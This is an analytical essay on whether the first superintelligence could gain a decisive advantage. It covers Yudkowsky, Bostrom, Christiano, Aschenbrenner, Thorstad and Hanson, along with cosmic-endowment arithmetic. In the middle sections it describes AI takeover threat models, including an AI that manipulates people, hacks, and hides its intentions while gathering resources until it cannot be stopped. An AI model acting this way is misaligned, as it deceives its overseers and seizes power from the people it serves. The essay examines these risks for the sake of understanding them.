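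The later version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006) argues that people underestimate intelligence because they think of the difference between a professor and a businessman, when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. Humans defeated lions by inventing weapons that no other animal could have anticipated, rather than with better claws, and he expects a superintelligence to surprise humans in the same way.

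Yudkowsky explains the speed of self-improvement by comparing it with a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished stacking uranium and graphite into the first nuclear reactor, or "pile". The reaction in a pile depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows for as long as k is above 1. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from Yudkowsky's long debate with Hanson in 2008, gives k for the first critical reaction as 1.0006. Although that is barely above 1, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi ran the pile for twenty-eight minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

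For a self-improving AI, k would be the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. If k were 0.9, the first improvement would start a series of about ten in total, and then the process would stop. If k were slightly above 1, it would keep going. Physicists needed years to build the nuclear pile, but once it was running, the reaction went at the speed of neutrons. Similarly, decades of slow AI research would not show that a self-improving AI would improve slowly.

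A process like this greatly favours whoever starts first. If capability doubled every two minutes, a rival that started an hour late would be thirty doublings behind, and so about a billion times less capable. An AI would presumably take longer than two minutes to double its capability, but the leader would still be far ahead if its head start covered many doublings.

The comparison is weak because the uranium in Fermi's pile behaved much the same throughout the run, whereas researchers usually make the easy improvements first. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, k will fall, perhaps below 1. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this objection and suggests that the resources needed for each further gain in intelligence may rise so fast that an AI would do better to use the intelligence it already has. In *Intelligence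 Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence in self-improvement as an open quantitative question, so his confidence in a sharp jump rests more on judgement than on measurement.

The term "recursive self-improvement" can hide this problem. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from a project where humans do almost all the work to one where AI does most of it. When humans do almost all the work, progress can go only about as fast as they can work. A laboratory's AI could therefore be helping to build the next one without giving the laboratory any prospect of leaving its competitors behind.

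Fermi's pile also did not stop others from building their own, and the Soviet Union had one by the end of 1946. To determine the future, the first machine must be able to stop later ones as well as outgrow them. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter defines a first-mover effect as a situation where the outcome for life from Earth depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold, such as the point where self-improvement sustains itself. Under this definition, that mind must be able to destroy humanity if it is hostile, and to protect humanity from later hostile AIs if it is friendly.

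His example of a first mover is our own species, which passed certain thresholds slightly before chimpanzees did and now has all the technology. But unlike chimpanzees, a competing AI laboratory would be trying to copy the leader's tools and hire away its engineers.

Yudkowsky also cared about which superintelligence came first because he thought a world with many of them would eventually go wrong. In 2001 he imagined each new AI founding its own independent community. Most would be good, but if people kept creating AIs, one would eventually attack everyone else. Even if every community had perfect defences, an evil one could torture its own inhabitants and no outsider could rescue them. He preferred a "Sysop", a friendly superintelligence that would act as the operating system for the solar system and prevent people from harming one another without consent.

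The card argument depends on whether attack is easier than defence at the highest level of technology, and Yudkowsky admitted that it "could go either way". It also assumes that the good AIs would not notice a dangerous newcomer and stop it together. The argument still explains why he put so much effort into making the first AI friendly. If there is a first-mover effect, the first AI is the only one that somebody has to make friendly.

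### Speed as a fraction

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he replaced the chain reaction with a simple formula:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort that each unit of improvement requires. At first, humans supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system itself supplies most of it.

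Suppose that a project's human researchers do 10 units of useful work a month and its AI does none. Each unit of improvement lets the AI do one more unit of work a month. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so the AI initially improves by one unit a month. How fast it improves after that depends on whether recalcitrance changes. The table gives the number of months until the humans and the AI together do 20, 100 and 1,000 units of work a month. Crossover comes at 20, when the AI does as much as the humans.

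| Recalcitrance | 20 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to power | 10 months | 90 months | 990 months |
| Stays at 10 | 7 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| Falls in inverse proportion to power | 5 months | 9 months | 9.9 months |

All three projects look alike in the first month. After that, the project with rising recalcitrance needs more than eighty years to reach a level that the one with falling recalcitrance reaches in under ten months.

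A rival might follow the same path three months later. If recalcitrance rises, the rival will be at 97 when the leader is at 100, and its relative disadvantage will keep shrinking. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, but the leader will always be about 35 percent ahead, which is hardly enough to take control of the world. The leader's relative lead keeps widening only if recalcitrance falls. In that case, the rival will be at 25 when the leader is at 100, and at about 32 when the leader reaches 1,000.

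Sufficiently fast exponential growth could still give the leader a huge advantage. In the example with constant recalcitrance, power doubles about every seven months, so a three-month lead amounts to less than half a doubling. If power doubled every week, the same lead would be thirteen doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. Judging the significance of a lead in months therefore also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving.

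Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive. Recalcitrance might be low near the human level if the project was missing only one important insight, or if there were already plenty of spare computers for the improved AI to run on. Optimization power would rise as investors noticed the progress, and again as the AI took over the work. These considerations are reasonable, but neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula helps show what people disagree about but can't settle the disagreement.

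KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion for readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that most of the improvement in a project's AI comes from the rest of the world until crossover, the point at which the AI starts to contribute most of its own improvement. If so, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar speed before then. A project that buys the same chips and reads the same papers as its rivals can expect to pull away only after crossover.

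### What the leader could do

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that could help an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. They are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and producing wealth. An AI that was far better than everyone else at one of these would have what he calls a "superpower".

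A superintelligence would not need all six abilities at the start. If it were superb at improving its own intelligence, it could use that ability to acquire the others. If it couldn't break into a bank's computers, it might earn the money honestly or persuade an employee to help. Bostrom imagines it planning in secret and appearing harmless while it gathers resources, then acting openly once people can no longer stop it.

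Bostrom also introduces the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". An agent is above this threshold if it could colonize and re-engineer a large part of the reachable universe, assuming it is patient, careful about existential risks and free of intelligent opposition. He thinks the threshold is quite low, because an agent with no enemies could spend ten thousand years developing a rocket and so would not have to be especially clever.

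The definition excludes opposition. It gives a reason to think that the winner of a struggle for the world could go on to use the cosmic endowment, even with only modest abilities, but it isn't evidence that an AI with such abilities could win that struggle.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the first superintelligence could become unrivalled without a very fast change. In a discussion with Katja Grace, he considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's.

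Another reader, diegocaleiro, replied that an AI need not outproduce the whole world. Controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. An AI could also steal wealth faster than the economy created it, or disrupt its opponents' ability to act together, as the Mafia does when it corrupts part of a police force. These are real possibilities, but most require the AI to be better at theft and deception than its opponents, who would by then have advanced AIs of their own unless the leader had surprised them.

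Christiano did agree with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect them. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, for example, a company that had owned 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

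### From "could" to "would"

Even if the first superintelligence could dominate the world, it might not do so. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it can the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but the future will not be full of them unless it has some reason to make them.

In 2001 he applied the same distinction to power. An entity could have absolute physical power and never use it, and humans might not even notice it was there. He thought people expect power to be used because humans have evolved a tendency to abuse it, and he saw no reason why an AI should share that tendency. He still believed that a friendly AI would decide to acquire this power and use it to protect people. A hostile AI would also want control, for its own purposes, so both of his main cases end with a dominant machine.

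The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to take over the world, but in *Superintelligence* Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might act differently from a human government. Governments often follow rules against conquest even when breaking them would benefit them. Their leaders may be unsure how strong their position is, or fear that their own generals will turn the new weapons on them. Humans are also averse to risk, since a country that is already comfortable has more to lose than to gain.

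A commenter named Larks illustrated the last point with numbers in the same discussion. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50 percent chance of ruling the world and a 50 percent chance of destruction, but an AI might accept it. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to control 1 percent of the world's resources by keeping the peace, it would rate a war with a 50 percent chance of controlling everything as fifty times better than peace.

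That calculation depends on the AI's goal. If 1 percent of the world's resources were enough to give the AI nearly everything it wanted, it would refuse the gamble for the same reason a comfortable country would. An AI that learned from human examples might also pick up human rules against conquest. Bostrom has shown that some possible AIs would use an advantage that a government would leave unused, but he hasn't shown how likely developers are to build one.

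However, if a cautious AI's superiority comes from a temporary lead, it will lose that superiority when its rivals catch up. Even if it only wanted to be left alone, it might decide to stop them while it could, especially if it expected one of them to be less restrained.

### The machine, its makers or a state

The people who control the first superintelligence, rather than the machine itself, might end up with unrivalled power. In 2003, Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He argued that all humans, at least, should get a significant share of the benefits. If those benefits were vast enough, he thought, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

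For the machine, its makers or a state to become unrivalled, the AI would have to be extraordinarily good at research and get far enough ahead that nobody could catch up in time. Each would also need a way to turn that superiority into control, as well as other things that differ among the three.

The machine can win only if it has goals of its own that give it a reason to take control, and its makers are unable or unwilling to stop it. The makers can win only if the machine obeys them and they keep it away from their own government, which can send police to their offices and switch off their electricity. Katja Grace similarly argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, a small group inside the project would have found that very hard to do.

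A state needs an obedient machine too, but it already has an army and the legal power to take over a company. It could therefore become unrivalled with a slower takeoff than a company would need, provided its lead over other states was long enough. It might not have to fight. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim the unowned resources of the solar system. It might then have a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and outgrow everyone else.

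Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for one company or government to rule the others, but they would protect much less against a machine that nobody could control. They could increase that danger if any of those parties might build such a machine by accident.

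Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones. Developers train modern AIs instead of writing their goals line by line, and they think this will produce machines with strange goals that nobody intended. In their view, it therefore makes no difference which company or country builds a superintelligence first, because none of them will control it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, they cite incentives to explain why industry leaders press on anyway.

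Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to states in Situational Awareness (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be decisive, or even a few months if the takeoff were rapid.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not show that a technological lead would work against Russia or China, but Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that swarms of mouse-sized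 drones could sabotage missiles, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many practical difficulties could slow progress.

The Gulf War also shows that a power able to dominate a country may not do so. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, then stopped and left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

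Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky agree that superintelligence would bring enormous power, but they give almost opposite advice because they disagree about who would hold it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", since each side would be too tempted to break away and race ahead. He wants the United States and its allies to win the race and use part of their lead to slow down and make the machine safe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence made with present methods, a lead of a few months would only determine which country lost control first.

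Aschenbrenner's own worries about espionage make a long American lead hard to count on. He wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal their most important algorithms, or even a finished AI. With a stolen copy of an automated researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion without repeating the earlier work. He thought it might even reach superintelligence first if it also took fewer precautions.

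## How one AI outcome came to carry the whole cosmic endowment

A race between AI laboratories would matter a great deal even if only the Earth were at stake, but early writers on existential risk thought the stakes were far larger. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the classic source for the figures, estimates how much humanity loses by leaving the stars unused and recommends caution rather than haste. The paper does not discuss an AI race, and the idea that one machine might decide what happens to those stars came from Bostrom's other writings.

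### Lives per second

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, which he took to have about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion). He estimated that a civilization with advanced nanotechnology could use each star's energy to run a planet-sized computer at 10^42 operations per second. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^17 operations per second, or fewer. This gives the number of simulated minds that could run at once:

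10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second / 10^17 operations per second for each mind = 10^38 minds

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^38 fewer lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

Readers who doubt that a computer could host a person can use Bostrom's other estimate. If an average star could support 10^10 biological people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. The two estimates differ enormously, but his argument requires only that both be huge.

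In *Superintelligence* (2014) he made a larger estimate, which covers every star that humanity could ever reach and the whole time that those stars shine. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a page on LessWrong, reprints the passage. Cosmic expansion will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach, so the total depends on how fast the probes travel. The range is roughly 10^18 to 10^20 stars, as Pablo (2022) also gives it. If a tenth of the stars at the upper end had a habitable planet, and each planet supported a billion people for a billion years, there would be room for about 10^35 lives of a hundred years each. Digital minds raise the figure much further:

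10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

Running one human mind for a century takes about 10^27 operations, so the available computation could support 10^58 lives. At the rate estimated in 2003, a billion years would have produced only 10^45. Most of the increase comes from counting ten million times as many stars and assuming computers 100,000 times as powerful around each.

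These are estimates of capacity, and a forecast would be much harder to make. Toby Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives, and considered Bostrom's figures perhaps the closest. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an article for people working on AI safety, uses a similar method to estimate about 10^54 years of good life and calls the calculation "extreme handwaving".

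Some readers of the LessWrong page raised the possibility that alien civilizations are also expanding, which would limit humanity's share. One suggested dividing the estimate by a thousand to account for this, which would still leave 10^55 lives. Another reader's doubt is harder to adjust for. Digital beings might be nearly immortal, easy to copy, or members of a swarm in which no individual matters much, so counting them in human lifetimes could be meaningless.

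### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom argues that avoiding extinction matters more than settling the stars sooner, because a civilization that dies out never settles them at all. He thinks this holds even if each second of delay means 10^29 fewer lives, in which case speeding up technology by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

If the stars will be usable for a billion years and will support good lives at a steady rate, starting ten million years late loses one percent of those lives. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same number on average. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Under the billion-year assumption, a laboratory that could finish a superintelligence ten years sooner should do so only if hurrying added less than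 a millionth of a percentage point to the risk.

Bostrom condensed this into the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He had proposed much the same rule in 2002 under the name "maxipok", which means maximizing the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some cosmic accident could always destroy everything, following maximin would mean acting as if extinction were imminent.

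In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom repeated maxipok but called it a rule of thumb at best. One reason for caution is that it treats all okay outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 99 percent chance of a future that puts a fifth of the endowment to good use, and another gives a 98 percent chance of one that does so with nine tenths. If both futures count as okay, maxipok favours the first policy, although the second would produce more than four times as much value on average. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill explores the complementary approach of improving the future that people get if they avoid catastrophe.

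### What the first superintelligence adds

*Astronomical Waste* does not rely on a singleton. Humanity could lose the endowment to an asteroid or an engineered plague as completely as to a machine, and two hundred rival countries might still settle the galaxy between them. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, roughly from most to least probable. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

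If the first-superintelligence claim is true, AI no longer belongs in the middle of such a list. A single event would then decide what happens to all those stars, and the outcome would depend on one set of goals.

Surviving an asteroid threat leaves open how humanity will use the cosmic endowment. Later generations may use it well or badly, and each can correct some of its predecessors' mistakes. A decisive superintelligence might leave them no chance to do so. In Bostrom's example from 2002, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Such a machine might be very good at surviving and settling other stars, but the 10^58 lives would still be lost because it would use those stars for calculation. The machine's makers could also waste most of the endowment by giving it narrow or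 selfish goals, an outcome Bostrom called a "shriek".

A singleton could also save the endowment. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that humanity's last and best chance to form one might come as it reaches technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities it could ever have. If humanity instead splintered into competing factions, it might never reunite, and war or a race to colonize space could use up what it had gained. This chance could therefore come in the same few years as the greatest danger.

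By 2014 Bostrom was discussing the two ideas together. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, one chapter of his book covers both how modest an unopposed singleton's abilities could be for it to take over much of the accessible universe and how many lives that universe could support. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critical essay, describes the urgency of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue good goals, as resting on the possibility that one agent could impose its goals on the world. This is slightly overstated, because several hostile AIs could kill everyone without any of them dominating the others, and so could a war between countries armed with AI. But without the first-superintelligence claim, it is hard to see why the goals of the first system should matter so much more than those of the tenth.

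### A model with two numbers

A simple model shows how much of the argument depends on that claim. Let q be the chance that the first superintelligence is decisive, and p the chance that its goals are good. Good goals mean that the whole endowment gets used well, and bad goals mean that none of it does. If the first system isn't decisive, some other fraction m of the endowment gets used well on average. Then

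Expected fraction used well = q × p + (1 − q) × m

Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × q. The table shows the gain for three illustrative values of q, since nobody has measured it, using Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives and his exchange rate of ten million years per point.

| q | Gain from one more point of p | In lives | As years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the endowment | 10^56 | 10 million |
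| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10^55 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 10^54 | 100,000 |

Even in the bottom row, the gain is far larger than anything else a person could normally hope to achieve. The value of q still matters, because if this project has astronomical value, other projects do too. When q is 0.01, there is a 99 percent chance that the outcome depends on how multiple powers manage to live together, so raising m by a point would be worth 99 times as much as raising p by a point. If both were equally easy to raise, people should concentrate on the first system only if q were above one half. Whether q is high or low depends on the size of the lead and what a leader could do with it.

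In this model, the value of raising p by one percentage point doesn't depend on how high p already is. Estimates of the danger differ widely. The philosopher Émile Torres reports that Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years at about one in ten, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. They could still agree on the value of one more point, though probably not on how hard it would be to gain.

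The model leaves out a lot. For example, a first superintelligence that isn't decisive might still end up with a tenth of the endowment, and its goals would determine how that tenth is used. If q is 0.01, a percentage point of p would then be worth about eleven times what the table shows.

Safety work can also change who wins the race. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 90 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of giving its AI good goals, while its only rival has a 30 percent chance of giving its AI good goals. The overall chance that the winning AI has good goals, p, is 48 percent. The laboratory then slows down to do more safety work, which raises its chance of giving its AI good goals to 60 percent but cuts its chance of winning to 60 percent. The delay leaves p at 48 percent.

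### Thorstad's objection

The model treats the endowment as a prize that humanity wins or loses once. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, considers what happens if the danger returns every century. He starts with a model that he credits to Ord, in which each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

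V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect any later century. If the risk is 20 percent per century, people who survive this century can expect five centuries' worth of value, including this one. Removing the risk raises the chance of surviving from 80 to 100 percent, so the expected value rises from four centuries' worth to five. If the risk is 0.1 percent, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries' worth, but the chance of surviving rises only from 99.9 to 100 percent, so the gain is again one century's worth. The gain is always v, whatever the risk was, and removing only a tenth of the risk gains only a tenth of v.

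The value of one century of human life is large but not astronomical. Reducing this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Cutting the risk in every future century does not add much value either. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them is worth five-ninths of the value of the present century. Thorstad also considers a model in which a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but about five million times if it is 0.02 percent. In these models, a higher estimate of the risk weakens the case that reducing it has astronomical value.

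Distance makes the problem worse. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 10^97, so the expected number of future lives is close to zero even if 10^58 are possible.

This argument has a gap. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, a single computer built around the Sun could run 10^25 minds. If people built it within two or three centuries, cutting this century's risk by even ten percent would be worth trillions of centuries like ours, with no fall in later risk. This reasoning works only for someone who counts simulated minds as people and expects them soon. To gain the rest of the endowment, a civilization has to survive for many millions of years, which requires the risk to fall almost to zero.

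Thorstad calls the view that it will do so the "time of perils" hypothesis. The risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) / s

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. The rest is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad's results for a ten percent cut, when the present risk is 20 percent, are these, in multiples of the present century's value:

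| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing a present risk to humanity has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and very little risk remains afterwards. Suppose a man has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend. If he can expect a long life after that, he should give up almost anything to survive Saturday. If the same daily danger will last all year, he will almost certainly die even if he makes Saturday safe, so he has little reason to sacrifice much for it.

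### Could a singleton end the danger?

A lasting singleton is one of the few proposed mechanisms for such a steep fall in risk, and Thorstad finds the others weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety until the risk shrank towards zero. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model attributes the risk to consumption, whereas most people who expect a catastrophe attribute it to new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth.

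Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the danger by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he leaves this aside as too complicated for the paper. This reply matters most here, and it has some advantages. A singleton could emerge within a century or so, if superintelligence arrives that soon, and by definition it would have the power to stop anyone who tries to build a doomsday virus. Bostrom adds that a mature civilization would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and could use superintelligent advice to foresee trouble.

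Thorstad discusses unity, though not in connection with AI. A country with five percent of the world's people has a twentieth of humanity's interest in survival, so uniting the world would make survival at most about twenty times as important to whoever governs. He thinks this increase is far too small. But a singleton would also be better able to act on that interest. Twenty governments that all fear an engineered plague may still fail to stop a laboratory in a twenty-first country, whereas a singleton could close it.

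*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity faces the danger of superintelligence only once, because superintelligence won't kill people if it is impossible or if they survive its arrival. But if AI accounts for about half of a 20 percent risk per century, the survivors would still face about ten percent per century from everything else, and their future would be worth only nine centuries. The reply suggests that a benign singleton might remove the other risks too, and accepts Thorstad's point that it would have to do so permanently.

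Giving an AI good goals would not be enough either. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would provide, along with the lower barriers to building dangerous technology. If he is right, a world full of obedient superintelligences could be more dangerous than the present one, because some of their owners would ask them to create plagues. In such a world r would rise after AI arrived. The reply to Thorstad therefore depends on there being a singleton as well as on its having good values.

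But a singleton is itself a source of risk. If it had a one percent chance per century of breaking up or turning bad, it would last only 99 full centuries on average before failing. The Tokugawa shogunate lasted about two and a half centuries, and few governments have lasted longer. A singleton would need a failure rate thousands of times lower than theirs, so human history gives little reason to expect one that lasts long enough. The evidence would have to come from whatever makes rule by a machine more durable than rule by people.

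A singleton could also achieve safety by giving up the endowment, for example by refusing to found distant colonies if it feared they might rebel. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, 10^16 lives would be lived. Those lives would perhaps be happy, but they are a minute fraction of 10^58. His 2002 paper counts a stable world government that permanently stops technological progress as an existential disaster.

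A singleton could also be bad from the start. Suppose that a world without a singleton faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, and so is worth four centuries, while a good singleton that lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 per century is worth about 10,000. If a bad singleton is worth nothing, someone who maximizes expected value should welcome any singleton with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being good. Hardly anybody would accept those odds, which result from treating permanent tyranny as no worse than extinction. If a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good, the chance of a good one has to be slightly better than even.

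So the reply to Thorstad works only for a singleton that is good, lasting and willing to use the stars. The expected value can be astronomical even if such a singleton is far from certain, provided that the assumed risk afterward is low enough. If there is a five percent chance that such a singleton will follow the dangerous period, and otherwise the danger continues, the 160 in Thorstad's table falls to about 8. With a later risk of one in a billion per century instead of one in 10,000, it would be about 800,000.

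### Whose lives count

The arithmetic also depends on Bostrom's ethical assumptions that the value of good lives adds up, so that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life is worth the same whenever it takes place. People who care about friendship, beauty or noble character can reach the same conclusion as utilitarians if they accept these assumptions. Bostrom thinks the assumptions can be relaxed a little. For instance, someone might value diversity, which increases little after the first few trillion people, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps adding up.

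He also writes that the argument could accommodate some discounting of the future. It couldn't accommodate much. If a life lost one percent of its value for each year it lay in the future, all 10^58 lives together would count for less than one present life if they were a million years away. Many philosophers think it arbitrary to value people less because they live later. But Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction has a similar effect, since benefits that may never arrive are worth less. An extinction risk of 20 percent per century works like a discount rate of about 0.2 percent per year.

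The most important alternative in *Astronomical Waste* is a "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. The people who would never be born if humanity died out are not victims on this view. Bostrom calculates that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, so one percentage point of that risk is equivalent to 60 million people dying 40 years early. This loss is terrible but comparable to those from poverty and disease, so the view would give a reasonable case for spending the same money on them.

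Bostrom adds that some people now alive might live to enjoy the endowment themselves, if technology stops ageing soon enough. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about one percent. Whether this makes the stakes astronomical for them depends on how much one person can gain from enormous resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money, but Bostrom suggests that someone with a much larger mind and billions of years to live might gain far more from such resources.

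If a safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived, a person-affecting utilitarian has to care about speed as well as safety. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On this view, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify waiting a little over a year, compared with ten million years for Bostrom's total utilitarian. This ethical disagreement therefore changes the acceptable delay by a factor of several million, more than any plausible disagreement about q could.

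Other moral views support preventing extinction without counting future lives. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. It also mentions a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. Someone who holds these views has good reason to worry about a hostile superintelligence, but no reason to think the threat is a trillion times more urgent if 10^58 future lives are at stake rather than 10^46.

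### Very small chances of very large gains

The remaining premise is that people should multiply an outcome's value by its probability, however small that probability is. In 2013 Bostrom gave a figure of 10^52 future lives a one percent chance of being correct. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. His own numbers give a result ten billion times larger than that. The slip makes no difference to his argument, which is a reason to be suspicious of it, because ordinary evidence will have trouble changing a conclusion that an error of that size doesn't affect.

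Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations, however small the probability, "fanaticism". Suppose a stranger claims that his prayers can save the endowment, and you think there is one chance in 10^40 that he is right. With 10^58 lives at stake, his prayers are worth 10^18 lives in expectation, so by this reasoning you should give him the money you had set aside for malaria nets. Most people think the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

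Drivers who ignored every chance below one in a million would not bother with a seat belt on a short trip, because their chance of dying on it is smaller than that. People could make exceptions for risks they run many times, but then someone has to decide which risks to group together.

The case for caring about the first superintelligence doesn't depend on chances as small as the stranger's. If q is 0.1 and a thousand researchers could together raise p by one percentage point, they would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding what happens to the endowment. Each researcher's share would be one in a million, which is small but not absurd. Governments routinely pay for safety measures that are no more likely to save any particular person.

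But those chances shrink quickly as doubts accumulate. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists the premises needed for AI to end the time of perils, including high risk now, an AI able to solve the other risks, a valuable future and a suitable moral theory. It describes all of them as controversial and a low credence in the combination as reasonable. Someone who gives the combination a ten percent chance can make the argument without fanaticism. At one in a trillion, the argument would rest almost entirely on the size of the endowment, and the stranger with the prayers could make the same argument.

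## The economic case for a world of many competing powers

No company has ever outgrown the rest of the world economy. Companies buy most of what they use from one another, and when one finds a better way of doing something, others usually copy it. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that AI will follow the same pattern. He expects intelligent machines to speed up economic growth enormously, perhaps more than a hundredfold, but he expects many owners and machines to share in it. If he is right, the first superintelligence is unlikely to determine the future by itself.

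### The symposium of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's singularity because conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine that topic. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued for two weeks on the Extropians list.

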